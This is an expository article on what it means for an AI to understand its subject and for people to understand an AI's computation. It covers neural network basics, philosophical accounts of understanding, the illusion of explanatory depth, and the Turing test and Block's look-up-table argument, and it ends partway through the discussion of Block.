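# Understanding as a criterion for advanced AI: what the word means and what would count as understanding an AI's computation

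## Two questions about understanding and the terms they need

Understanding is one standard by which people judge artificial intelligence, and it raises two questions. The first is whether an AI system understands the things it deals with, such as a language, a theorem or a patient's symptoms. The second is whether anyone understands the AI system, meaning that they can say which computations inside it produce its answers. The two questions are easy to confuse because people express both as a worry that "real understanding" is missing, but either kind of understanding could exist without the other.

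People use the word "understanding" partly to judge how advanced an AI system is. *Beyond World Models* (2025) quotes two researchers who use it this way. Yann LeCun wrote in 2022 that humans and animals learn about and understand the world in ways far beyond current machine learning. Andrew Ng said in 2023 that language models do understand the world to some extent, though he conceded that there is no widely agreed scientific test for understanding.

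The word "understanding" also serves as a reason for trust. In *GPT-6 Astra*, its September 2026 announcement of the model, OpenAI cited improvements in "understanding user intent" and told users they could delegate tasks with greater confidence. *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026), a review by authors from philosophy, psychology and computer science, points out that whether it is acceptable to let an AI psychiatrist prescribe drugs could depend on what people take it to understand. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, applies the standard to the makers of AI instead. He argues that as long as nobody understands the internal mechanisms of these systems, nobody can reliably predict or rule out harmful behaviour.

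### What a neural network is

Nearly all the systems in this debate are neural networks, which are programs that turn numbers into other numbers by passing them through layers of simple units. The units are called neurons, after the brain cells that loosely inspired them. Each neuron multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by a weight, which is a number specific to that connection. It then adds up the products and applies a simple fixed rule to the total, such as replacing a negative total with zero. The result is the neuron's activation, which goes to the next layer.

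Suppose a neuron has two incoming connections, with weights 0.5 and −1. If the numbers 4 and 1 arrive, the total is 2 − 1 = 1, and the activation is 1. If 2 and 3 arrive, the total is 1 − 3 = −2, and the activation is 0. Here, as in a whole network, the weights stay fixed while the network runs, and the activations depend on the input.

A training program sets the weights automatically. They usually start out as random numbers, so the first outputs are useless. The program feeds in an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this over an enormous number of examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how the first layers of a network that processes images can come to detect edges and basic shapes, and deeper layers can come to combine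 these into faces or objects, without a programmer writing those detectors.

A language model is a neural network trained this way on large amounts of text. Its basic task is to predict the next piece of text from the text before it. To write, the program picks a likely next piece, adds it to the text and runs the network again. After this initial training, developers train the model further by rewarding outputs that people prefer or that a checker confirms are correct. Most current models use a network design called the transformer, which has a mechanism called attention that lets the network use relevant words elsewhere in the text when it processes a word.

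Bengio and colleagues also distinguish a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat window, web access and other software.

### Why a list of the weights is not an explanation

In one sense, someone who has every weight of a neural network has nothing left to find out. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, observe that the weights and the elementary operations are a complete description of the network, so anyone who has them can compute any activation on any input and run any experiment. But they report that neither they nor anyone they know can say how an image network tells a cat from a dog, except by pointing to the weights.

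The same two researchers fully understand the code that produces such a network. It can fit in fewer than 100 lines, and they teach it to students. The trained network has millions of weights, and today's language models have billions. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of attempts to explain networks, that people specify how models learn but not what they learn. Ordinary software is different. Amodei notes that when a character in a video game speaks a line, it is because a human programmed that line in.

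A list of weights doesn't explain what a network's parts do. Amodei describes a neuron in an image network that responds to cars, partly by detecting wheels underneath. This explanation supports the prediction that suppressing the wheel detectors should make the car detector respond less. In the list of weights, the same fact is a handful of unlabelled numbers among millions. Millière and Buckner (2024) argue in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* that a language model could in principle be written out as a single gigantic function, but the formula would be useless for explaining why the model behaved as it did in a particular case. They argue that such an explanation requires identifying the components, what each contributes, and what changes when someone interferes with them.

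Lillicrap and Kording go further and doubt that a short explanation always exists. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but three rules are enough to make a player unbeatable. Nobody has found such a list for Go. Despite centuries of instructional books, any small set of rules still leaves out much that would improve play. Lillicrap and Kording suspect that networks with broad, human-like abilities are more like Go, because such networks mostly have to learn particular facts about a complicated world, such as that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that children and clowns tend to hold them. Physicists can summarise a gas by its temperature and pressure because its atoms are interchangeable, but the parts of a brain are not. They think this argument also applies to trained networks.

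They present this as a conjecture, based on the premise that, "at least so far", people can understand only what they can describe compactly. They also allow that someone might one day describe what a network does in an "intermediate language" between the training code and the raw weights. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out which computations a trained network performs and how, are in effect looking for that language.

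### The form "S understands T"

Chen and colleagues propose that every claim about understanding should fit the form "system S understands target T", with both S and T specified. This precision matters because whether something counts as understanding can depend heavily on which system and target are meant.

The first term to specify is S. In the question "Do language models understand logic problems?", S might be the whole class of such models, or one trained model with its weights frozen. It might be that model with outside help, such as a web search or a person who prompts it to reason step by step. Or it might be the model and the person as a unit, in which case the understanding need not be in either alone.

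A recent result shows how much the choice matters. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. ARC Prize, which runs the test, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) that GPT-6 Astra scored at best 62.7% with the standard surrounding software, which carries forward only the notes the model selects. It scored 99.9% with different software that preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. Those two runs used different settings for how much the model reasons, but when both were set to "high", the gap was wider, at 54.8% against 99.9%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar result with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. No frontier model on the official leaderboard had solved any level beyond the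 first in one of the games, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six when it ran in OpenAI's own software.

The scores fit two descriptions of GPT-6 Astra's understanding of these games. In the first, the model plus a memory understands them, while the model plus a notepad understands them only in part. In the second, the model understood them all along, but the standard software kept discarding its intermediate work. Someone who says only "Astra" hasn't specified which description they mean.

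T needs the same care. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) splits the usual question about language models into two, first whether they understand human language and then whether understanding language gives them an understanding of the wider world. Someone could consistently answer yes to the first and no to the second.

The form also fits the question about people, where S is a person or a profession and T is the machine. "Nobody understands neural networks" is false if T is the training code and, on Lillicrap and Kording's account, close to true if T is the trained network. T can also be the subject the machine was working on. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) argues for keeping this target separate, because understanding a phenomenon differs from understanding how an AI generates its outputs. A biologist might have good evidence that a predicted protein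 structure is right, and know what it means for a disease, without knowing how the network produced it.

### Two ways to predict a fall

Even with S and T fixed, two people can agree on every fact about a machine and still disagree about whether it understands. Chen and colleagues show this with two imaginary programs that each take a number of seconds and return the distance an object falls in that time.

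One program, LOOK-UP, holds a table of distances that somebody measured by dropping things and timing them, and it returns the entry for the time in question. The other, EQUATION, computes d = 0.5gt², where d is the distance, t the time and g the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared. That gives 4.9 metres after one second, 19.6 after two and 44.1 after three. On one test, LOOK-UP gets 83% of the answers right and EQUATION gets 76%.

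EQUATION can be less accurate than LOOK-UP because its formula omits air resistance, which makes a real ball fall somewhat less than 44.1 metres in three seconds. LOOK-UP's entry includes that effect because it comes from a measurement made in air.

The two scientists in the example disagree about which program has the deeper understanding of falling objects. Dr Benchmark picks LOOK-UP because it scores higher. Dr Decode picks EQUATION because its formula captures how distance depends on time, which is at best implicit in a table. More testing of the same kind will not settle this, because they disagree about how the scores relate to understanding. Dr Benchmark thinks good performance *constitutes* understanding, at least in part. Dr Decode thinks it is only *evidence* of understanding, as a fever is evidence of an infection, and that what constitutes understanding is inside the program.

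Dr Benchmark therefore holds a version of the ability account, in which understanding something means being able to do certain things with it. Dr Decode holds an internal-model account, in which understanding something means having the right representation or algorithm inside. Philosophers have refined both accounts without agreeing on either.

An account of understanding as ability need not favour LOOK-UP, though. If both programs are asked about 2.5 seconds, a time missing from the table, EQUATION returns 30.6 metres and LOOK-UP returns nothing. Someone who holds the ability account can therefore prefer EQUATION for its wider ability, and agree with Dr Decode's verdict but for a different reason. They would count the failure at 2.5 seconds as itself a lack of understanding, while Dr Decode would count it as a symptom of one. If the table had an entry for every time that anyone will ever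 ask about, the symptom would disappear, but Dr Decode would still judge that LOOK-UP lacks understanding because it would still be using a table.

The distinction also matters outside thought experiments, as when researchers give a machine an exam meant for humans. A high mark in the bar exam is good evidence that a law graduate understands the law, since in humans the mark tends to go with relevant knowledge, experience and skill. GPT-4 scored in the top 10%, and Chen and colleagues ask whether the same inference holds for a system with no legal experience and perhaps without the general ability that the exam measures in humans. Millière and Buckner add that errors can mislead too, as when a tired speaker who knows the grammar botches a sentence. Likewise, EQUATION scores 76%, but the air causes its misses, so they are poor evidence that it has gravity wrong.

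*The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) holds that disputes over whether current AI understands are often less about the facts than about what understanding requires. It also warns that clarifying the concepts cannot by itself determine whether a given system understands, which also requires examining the system.

### Four cases

The two imaginary programs provide half of the argument that whether a machine understands its subject is independent of whether people understand the machine. People understand both programs completely. If Dr Decode is right, EQUATION has some understanding of falling objects, at least of those falling in a vacuum. By the same standard, LOOK-UP has none. People can therefore understand a machine completely whether or not the machine understands its subject.

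GPT-6 Astra may be the opposite of LOOK-UP, a machine that arguably understands its subject while people do not understand the machine. ARC Prize reports that it turned unfamiliar games into compact symbolic models, writing the mechanics as logical rules and inventing a shorthand to track the state of play. On 96% of levels it needed fewer actions than the median human tester. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry who had campaigned for symbolic world models for nearly a decade, accepts in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that the system builds such models. He adds that nobody knows how robust the ability is, and that as a scientist he finds it disappointing to know so little about how the system works. The system's understanding is only arguable because the shorthand is something the model wrote, and it doesn't show what the network computed to write it.

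In the remaining case, the answer to both questions is no. Chen and colleagues cite a network that other researchers trained on taxi routes. It predicted routes well, but when those researchers used its predictions to test what map of the city it had formed, they found impossible streets. This counts against saying that the network understood the city, if understanding requires an accurate internal model. The test used sequences of predictions and did not trace the computations that produced them, so it showed that the map was wrong but not how the network predicted routes.

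## Why no definition of understanding has won agreement

Philosophers who write about understanding tend to agree that a student who has memorised many facts from a textbook can know a lot and understand very little, and that what the student lacks has something to do with how the facts fit together. They disagree about what a person grasps when they understand something, what grasping it consists of, and whether what they grasp has to be true.

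The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* distinguishes understanding why something is so, such as why a house burned down, from understanding a whole subject, such as chemistry. Several definitions of understanding fit one use of the word well and the other badly.

### Knowing the cause

The oldest proposal, which goes back to Aristotle, is that understanding why something happened means knowing what caused it. On this view, someone who knows that a house burned down because of faulty wiring understands why it burned down. The proposal is attractive because it relies only on knowledge and causes, which philosophers have studied for much longer than understanding.

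Bradford Skow's litmus paper example, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), challenges the proposal that understanding why something happened is just knowing why it happened. A woman sees the paper turn red and learns that this is because someone dipped it in acid. She now knows why it turned red, but Skow denies that she understands why, because she has no idea how acid turns paper red. Defenders of the proposal reply that people chopping onions understand why their eyes are watering, though few of them know the chemistry. Stephen Grimm argues that if understanding always required knowing the mechanism, most of what we ordinarily call understanding would not count. Paulina Sliwa answers that such people do understand, though perhaps not very much. Palmira (2019), in *Defending Nonreductionism About Understanding*, rejects the whole approach and argues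 that knowledge is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding.

James Woodward's work offers a more exact way to say what the woman lacks. As Chen and colleagues explain, Woodward traces the metaphor of "seeing" how things are connected back to an ability to answer the question "What if things had been different?" Suppose a tumble dryer won't start because it is unplugged. A person who has only heard the sentence "it's because it's unplugged" can probably say that the dryer would start if someone plugged it in. To work out that it wouldn't start during a power cut even if plugged in, the person must know that the plug matters because it brings in electricity. A repairer could also say what would happen if the plug were in but the drive belt had snapped.

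The woman with the litmus paper scores low on this test, but not zero. She can guess that the paper would have kept its colour without the acid, but she can't say what ammonia would have done. Supporters of the ability account can adopt the test as a definition of understanding, and supporters of the internal-model account can adopt it as evidence of understanding. Grimm suggests that a person who can answer such questions has a "mobile" mental map, in which arrows join the things that can vary, and can imagine changing one of them and follow the effects along the arrows.

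Grimm (2006), in *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?*, had already argued, against most epistemologists who had considered the matter, that understanding is a kind of knowledge. Grimm (2014), in *Understanding as knowledge of causes*, refined the view by arguing that a person who understands knows the causal relationship itself, including how things would have gone under other conditions, and does not just accept a true sentence about the cause. This explains why the woman in the litmus paper case lacks understanding, since she accepts the true sentence but does not grasp the relationship.

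Mathematics is harder for Grimm to account for, because nothing causes 2 × 2 to equal 4. He therefore allows kinds of dependence besides causation, such as the dependence of a whole on its parts. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this may cover understanding why 2 × 2 = 4, but it is doubtful that it covers understanding mathematics. In *Understanding as Compression*, Wilkenfeld argues that understanding an event can also depend on its effects. Understanding the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand, for example, sometimes mainly means seeing its role in starting the First World War, which was an effect of the assassination and not a cause.

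Like Grimm, Kareem Khalifa ties understanding to knowledge, but to knowledge of explanations rather than causes. He thinks that understanding something means knowing a correct explanation of it, and that people who fall short of this still understand to the extent that they get the benefits such knowledge would bring. In his view, this takes no mental abilities beyond those scientists use to test explanations and discard bad ones. A possible counterexample is someone who has a complete explanation of how Michelangelo's *David* came to exist between 1501 and 1504 but has a poor understanding of why it is beautiful. Khalifa can reply that this person lacks a different explanation, one of the statue's beauty, which is a fair reply if such an explanation exists.

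Michael Strevens argues that the right explanation of an event lays out its causes and leaves out every detail that made no difference to whether it occurred. Rasputin ate poisoned cakes but died by drowning, so an explanation of his death should leave out the poison. On this view, someone understands the death when they grasp a correct explanation of this kind. Wilkenfeld accepts much of this for events, but points out that people also understand mathematical proofs, which have no causal history.

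### Grasping connections and using them

Jonathan Kvanvig holds that understanding a subject means grasping the explanatory and conceptual connections between the pieces of information that make it up. A conspiracy theorist with a well-worked-out story also sees how everything connects, so Kvanvig adds that the central beliefs must be true, while minor ones may be false. He then has to explain which beliefs are central, and to accept that a historian with thousands of true beliefs about a war and one false central belief does not understand the war at all.

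Catherine Elgin also ties understanding to a comprehensive and coherent body of information, but she doesn't require the central beliefs to be true. Her example is a seven-year-old who thinks that humans descended from apes. This central belief is strictly false, she says, because humans and the other great apes share an ancestor that was not an ape. Elgin still thinks the child has some grasp of evolution and is better off than someone who denies that humans evolved. That seems right, though it gives her less reason to deny that the conspiracy theorist has understanding.

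Kvanvig relies heavily on the word "grasp", and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy complains that he leaves it as a metaphor or never develops it. Alison Hills replaces the metaphor with a list. In her account, someone who understands why the house burned down is able to:

1. follow another person's explanation of why it burned down;
2. explain it in their own words;
3. conclude, from the information that the wiring was faulty, that the house burned down, or probably did;
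4. draw the matching conclusion in a similar case, such as an overloaded socket in a neighbour's flat;
5. give the faulty wiring as the reason, on hearing that the house burned down;
6. give the right reason in the similar case.

Hills treats all six abilities as necessary, though she allows that people have them to different degrees and that some cases may call for others. This is why taking someone's word is often not enough for understanding. A person may believe a friend who says that giving to charity is right because we owe help to the very needy, but have only a dim sense of how that reason supports the conclusion.

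Christoph Kelp argues that understanding does not require abilities. He imagines an agent who knows everything, including which truths follow from which, but is entirely passive and never draws an inference. Kelp says this agent surely understands everything. Supporters of the ability account can disagree, since they never thought that knowing all the facts was enough. They could also reply that an unexercised ability is still an ability, so the case counts against their account only if the agent *could not* draw inferences, and then it is much less obvious that the agent understands. Emily Sullivan questions whether abilities distinguish understanding from knowledge. She argues that even to know that a traffic light is red, a person must be able to get the colour right if it changes.

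Henk de Regt argues that scientists understand a phenomenon when they can explain it with a theory that is intelligible to them. A theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without exact calculation. For example, a physicist who pictures a gas as moving particles can tell without calculating that heating a sealed container of gas will raise the pressure, because the particles will hit the walls harder.

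The account fits physics better than it fits car repair. Mechanics can make sense of an engine they have never seen before, probably without using a theory. Intelligible theories can also be wrong. Chemists once explained burning as the release of a substance called phlogiston, which does not exist. De Regt and Victor Gijsbers hold that those chemists did understand combustion. Khalifa is more guarded and speaks of "proto-understanding".

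### Storing less and recovering more

Wilkenfeld's own proposal starts from students who cram for a logic exam. They may recite a derivation of 20 or 30 steps that their teacher has not memorised. The teacher can rebuild it from a few basic facts and rules, and Wilkenfeld takes this ability to be the teacher's understanding, not just a result of it. He recalls a fellow student who had memorised a long proof about a logical system so that he could write it out quickly, and who would have been lost if he had forgotten one trivial step in the middle.

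Wilkenfeld defines understanding comparatively. In a given context, one person understands a thing better than another to the extent that they can generate more information of a useful kind about it from a shorter accurate representation. The representation's length is the length of a general hypothesis plus the length of the data when described using that hypothesis. For example, if a million-digit string alternates between 0 and 1, the hypothesis "it alternates, starting with 0" leaves nothing else to store.

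Wilkenfeld describes a difficult case for his own account. Suppose 22 measurements lie roughly along a simple curve, a quadratic, with some random error in each. A much more complicated curve, with powers up to the tenth, follows the data more closely, including the errors. Recovering the data exactly from the quadratic also requires storing 22 separate errors, which takes more room than storing the complicated curve. His account therefore implies that the person with the complicated curve understands the 22 measurements better, which sounds wrong. Wilkenfeld accepts this result for someone who wants to understand "these data and no other". But he says the quadratic is still better for understanding how the data fit into the wider world, because it predicts new measurements more accurately.

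Another objection is that some compression doesn't aid understanding. For example, abbreviating a run of similar symbols in a proof saves space but doesn't help anyone follow the argument. Wilkenfeld replies that he is describing understanding in people, and that hardly anyone could store a proof that way, though it would be a fine way for a computer to store one. This answers the objection for people but leaves it unclear which kinds of compression should count as understanding in a machine.

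### Whether understanding has to be true

Knowledge requires truth, but it is much less clear whether understanding does, because science often uses deliberate falsehoods. Physicists reason about frictionless planes, economists reason about perfectly rational agents, and the ideal gas law leaves out the long-range forces between molecules. These idealisations seem to help people understand real slopes, markets and gases, so some philosophers conclude that understanding does not require truth.

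Elgin compares an idealisation to a paint sample in a hardware shop. The sample may differ slightly from jonquil yellow, but it still lets a customer see what the shade is like. Strevens thinks the falsehood has a more specific purpose, which is to show what makes no difference to the behaviour under study. On his view, setting the forces between molecules to zero misdescribes a gas but correctly shows that those forces make no difference to, for example, the way its pressure rises as its volume shrinks.

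Those who insist on truth can also reply that scientists can use a claim without believing it. Competent scientists know that the ideal gas law is an idealisation, so they hold no false belief when they use it, and a scientist who took it literally would understand gases less well. This reply works well for frictionless planes but less well for another of Elgin's cases, Copernicus's theory that the Earth moves round the Sun in a circle. Teachers today can present the circle as a useful simplification of an ellipse, but for Copernicus it was part of the theory. Someone who requires true central beliefs must either say that Copernicus did not understand the motion of the planets or find a way to treat the circle as a minor point.

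Both extreme positions are hard to defend. If no belief has to be true, a consistent drug-induced delusion could count as understanding. Requiring every belief to be true would disqualify an expert for one small mistake.

### Luck and degrees

Luck matters because it could show that understanding is not a kind of knowledge. Epistemologists generally agree that a belief that is true only by accident is not knowledge, however reasonable it is. For example, someone mistakes a sheep-shaped rock in a field for a sheep, and a real sheep happens to be standing behind the rock. Their belief that there is a sheep in the field is true and reasonable, but it isn't knowledge.

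Kvanvig thinks understanding can survive such accidents. He imagines a history book full of errors about the Comanche, and a reader whose dyslexia happens to turn every error into a truth. Kvanvig says this reader understands the subject if they grasp how it all fits together. Duncan Pritchard thinks this goes too far, and compares two cases in which a homeowner asks why their house burned down. In the first, the owner asks a real fire officer, who correctly blames the wiring, but everyone else nearby is an impostor who would have given a wrong answer. Pritchard holds that the owner understands why the house burned down but does not know why, since they could easily have asked an impostor. In the second, the owner asks an impostor who happens to give the right answer, and Pritchard holds that the owner has neither understanding nor knowledge.

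Hills reaches a similar conclusion using an example that doesn't involve luck. A student learns from a book why Napoleon was a great general. Her history teacher, who is usually reliable, then tells her that he was not one, and she ignores the teacher. Hills thinks the student still understands why Napoleon was great, even though the teacher's statement has undermined her knowledge. If either Hills or Pritchard is right, understanding can exist without knowledge, and Khalifa's definition is false as it stands. Grimm denies that understanding can exist without knowledge, and argues that accidents undermine both in the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports mixed results from experiments on whether people still attribute understanding to someone when luck is involved.

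Nearly everyone accepts that one person can understand a subject better than another, but people disagree about how much is needed to understand it at all. Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, notes that complete understanding of a phenomenon would require full knowledge of every variable and condition in a causal system, which no human has. Kelp lets the context decide, so that people understand a subject when they come close enough to complete, well-connected knowledge to be likely to succeed at the task at hand. Wilkenfeld similarly holds that a student in an introductory history class can understand the subject in that class but not in a room full of experts. J. Adam Carter objects that the student still understands it among the experts, and that it would be better to say the experts understand more. On either view, two people can agree on everything a student can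 do and still disagree about whether the student understands.

### The feeling of understanding

People often judge their own understanding by the feeling that something makes sense. The philosopher of science Carl Hempel distrusted the notion of understanding because a bad explanation can also produce that feeling. De Regt answered that the feeling is separate from understanding and that neither guarantees the other.

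The best-known evidence for separating them comes from a 2002 study by the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil of what they called the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and rated how well they understood how 48 items worked, such as a zipper and a can opener. They then wrote step-by-step causal explanations of four of the items, answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated themselves again. Their ratings were lower after they tried to explain the items. People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts such as national capitals, the plots of films, or procedures such as cooking pasta.

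The first experiment had only 16 participants, all Yale students, according to the encyclopedia article *Illusion of explanatory depth*. *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees* (Körner, Schütz and Petersen, 2024) found the effect again for devices in three studies with 607 people in total.

The reason the ratings fall is less certain. The usual explanation is that people who try to explain a zipper discover gaps in what they know about zippers. Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, tested this by asking 240 people to rate their understanding of six devices, explain one of them, and rate all six again. The ratings fell for the device people had explained and also for the other five. That experiment had no comparison group, so people might have given lower ratings just because they were asked a second time. Two further experiments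 included people who copied out a text instead of explaining something, and the researchers still found that trying to explain one thing, such as a zipper, led people to report knowing less about something unrelated, such as how snow forms.

So part of the drop may be a general loss of confidence, and its size is a poor measure of the gap in any one piece of knowledge. But the result, if anything, strengthens de Regt's point about the feeling of understanding. After failing to explain a zipper, people feel they understand snow less well, even though they know as much about snow as before.

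The illusion probably arises partly because people mix up different targets of understanding. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone trying to pair a phone with a wireless speaker who asks, "How does this work?" They want instructions, not an account of short-range radio waves. When a psychologist asks about a device's mechanism, a person who can operate it may instead answer the easier question of how to use it. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that the illusion also arises because people count as their own knowledge whatever they could easily get from a search engine or an AI system, and predicts that it will grow as such sources become easier to use. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) argues that scientists may be subject to the illusion too.

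### A circle in the definitions

Since people can't rely on the feeling of understanding, they need another way to tell who understands, but the main definitions risk being circular. The woman in the earlier example knows only that acid turned the litmus paper red. A philosopher would say that she doesn't grasp the connection between the acid and the colour. If asked what grasping is, the philosopher would describe it as the ability to explain the connection, predict new cases and answer what-if questions.

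But not every ability counts as understanding. The woman can already repeat her one-sentence explanation to other people. Wilkenfeld denies that people understand much if they know only which button starts a program that produces predictions. The philosopher therefore has to choose which abilities count. The obvious way is to keep those that show understanding and drop those that rote learning or a machine could supply, but then the definition depends on already knowing what understanding is.

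Requiring that abilities come from the right internal representation does not settle which abilities count as understanding, because the person must also use the representation well. Chen and colleagues describe a case in which researchers find that someone's brain encodes Newton's law of gravitation, but the person commonly misapplies the law. We would hesitate to say that this person understands it. Using the representation well means applying the law where it holds and drawing the right consequences from it, which sounds like using it with understanding. Wilkenfeld (2013), in *Understanding as representation manipulability*, states that the practical effects of a representation determine whether it confers understanding, which again makes understanding depend on abilities.

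Hills and Woodward have a partial answer. Taken literally, their definitions are not circular, because Hills lists six abilities without mentioning understanding, and anyone can check whether a person answers a set of what-if questions correctly. The circularity returns when someone asks why these abilities are the right ones, because the answer is that they fit the cases in which we would already say that a person understands. Definitions of everyday words are usually supported this way, and Wilkenfeld admits that his main guide is his own intuitions about cases. This kind of support does little harm while people agree about the cases, but it can't persuade anyone when they disagree, as they do about a look-up table that contains every answer.

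Khalifa avoids this problem by defining understanding in terms of knowledge and correct explanation alone, without "grasping" as a separate element. This removes the metaphor, but it implies that the woman with the litmus paper understands, if only slightly.

Other philosophers give up on a single definition. Wilkenfeld (2017) argues in *Muddy understanding* that understanding should be assessed on two separate scales, accuracy and intelligibility, the second of which brings abilities with it. The chemists who believed in phlogiston score well on intelligibility, because of what they could do with their theory, but badly on accuracy. The student who memorised the logic proof scores well on accuracy but badly on intelligibility. With two scales, nobody needs to argue about which one measures real understanding. The drawback is that two scores don't give a yes or no answer, so an examiner who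 must pass or fail the student still has to decide how much each score matters.

Chen and colleagues also accept that the word has several senses, and that a system can satisfy one without satisfying another. They recommend asking narrower questions instead. Besides naming the system and the target, anyone who makes a claim about understanding should say which sense they mean, which internal properties or patterns of performance matter for it, and whether their evidence is about those properties or patterns. If the evidence covers less than the claim, they should narrow the claim. EQUATION, whose formula ignores air resistance, might then get credit for understanding falls in a vacuum but not falling objects in general.

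For the litmus paper, the narrower questions would be whether the woman can predict what ammonia does to it, whether she can explain the result to someone else, and whether she knows any of the chemistry. People can check the answers to all of these. Pritchard would probably say that these questions miss something, because he thinks an inquiry properly ends in understanding. He argues that someone who learns from a reliable source that the Moon's gravity causes the tides will keep asking questions until they see *how* it causes them. If he is right, some of the narrower questions matter more than others, and we still need an account of understanding to decide which.

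## Judging understanding by what a system can do

All the narrower questions about the litmus paper concern what the woman can do with what she knows. People can put such questions to a machine as easily as to a person, without looking inside either one. AI researchers mostly work this way already. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) says that most deep learning research assumes studying a model's behaviour is enough to explain what it can do.

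### The imitation game and the oral exam

The best-known behavioural test comes from Alan Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). Turing wanted to replace the question "Can machines think?", which he considered "too meaningless to deserve discussion". In his game, a man and a woman sit out of sight while an interrogator exchanges typed messages with both and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. In the version that most people now call the Turing test, the interrogator has to tell a machine from a person. Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of getting it right after five minutes.

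Turing discussed understanding in his reply to Professor Jefferson, who had said that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt. Turing replied that examiners already use a version of his game, the oral exam, to find out whether someone really understands a subject or has "learnt it parrot fashion". He imagined an examiner asking a sonnet-writing machine whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day" in its first line. The machine answers that "a spring day" wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, and the machine says that nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner objects that Christmas is a winter's day, the machine answers that the phrase means a typical winter's day. Turing doubted that Jefferson would dismiss such a machine as "an easy contrivance", a phrase Turing took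 to cover things like a recording of someone reading a sonnet, with a switch to turn it on.

Ludwig Wittgenstein's philosophy of language leads to a similar view of understanding. He held that the meaning of a word can be identified with how people use it. Chen and colleagues explain that others extended this to the claim that someone understands the word "bottle" when they can use it appropriately in different contexts, regardless of what happens in their head.

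Put together, these ideas give an argument for the ability account as it applies to machines:

1. To understand something is to be able to do certain things with it, such as answering new questions about it and saying what would happen if things were different.
2. A machine that can do these things has the same ability as a person who can, however differently it works inside.
3. Long and varied questioning can show whether a machine can do them.
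4. Therefore a machine that keeps answering as well as a person who understands the subject understands it too.

Turing's main argument for judging machines this way is that we have no other way of judging people. If you could only know that a machine thinks by *being* the machine, you should also doubt that other people think. But Turing accepted that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking and still play the game badly, because it thinks so differently from a person. So failing the test doesn't prove that a machine lacks understanding.

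People still disagree about whether language models have passed the Turing test and what a pass would show. Rapaport (2026) defends Turing by arguing that what intelligence "really is" matters less than whether we take a language model to be intelligent. That may well describe how people will come to talk about machines, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether taking a model to be intelligent would be a mistake.

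### A machine with an answer for everything

Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that a machine could pass every such test and have no intelligence. By "intelligence" he meant having thought or reason, not being clever. Philosophers have since used his example against behavioural accounts of understanding as well.

Block first made the behavioural view as strong as he could. He removed the human judge, because judges can be gullible or prejudiced. He also required a capacity to answer sensibly instead of a tendency to, so that a paralysed person, or a clever person pretending to be stupid, would still count as intelligent. On the resulting definition, a system has conversational intelligence if it has the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks, "whatever they may be".

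Block's counterexample starts with the fact that a person can type only a limited number of sentences in an hour. Since English has a finite number of words, the number of possible hour-long conversations is also finite. A very large, well-funded team could in principle list them all and keep the ones in which the second speaker always replies sensibly. To make the replies convincing, the team might write down what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.

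The machine stores this list and only looks up replies in it. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations on the list that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and types its second sentence. When the interrogator responds, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences, picks one and types the fourth. It repeats this until the hour is up.

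The machine satisfies the definition because it has a sensible reply to anything that anyone could type. But Block says it has the intelligence of a toaster. If it makes a clever pun, a programmer thought of that pun years earlier. Block compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. His moves are brilliant, but they are no evidence that he is a good player.

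Block doesn't think his argument rules out intelligence in every computer that people program. He says a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would have its own intelligence, just as a child's intelligence belongs to the child and not to the parents. His argument also doesn't depend on the list having been written by programmers. If it had come together by cosmic accident, he says, the machine would be just as unintelligent, because looking things up is too elementary a process. He admits that he can't say much about what richer kind of process intelligence needs, but he thinks he doesn't have to, just as someone doesn't need a theory of life to reject a definition that makes paper clips alive.

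He claims only that at least one way of producing sensible replies, looking them all up, does not count as intelligence. He doesn't think that intelligent beings must work the way humans do. If Martians turned out to have quite different mental machinery, denying that they think would be chauvinism.

### How large the table would be

Block cites the psychologist George Miller's estimate that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words. Block supposes, "utterly arbitrarily", that 10¹⁵ of them make sense, and that an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences. That gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰⁰, possible conversations.

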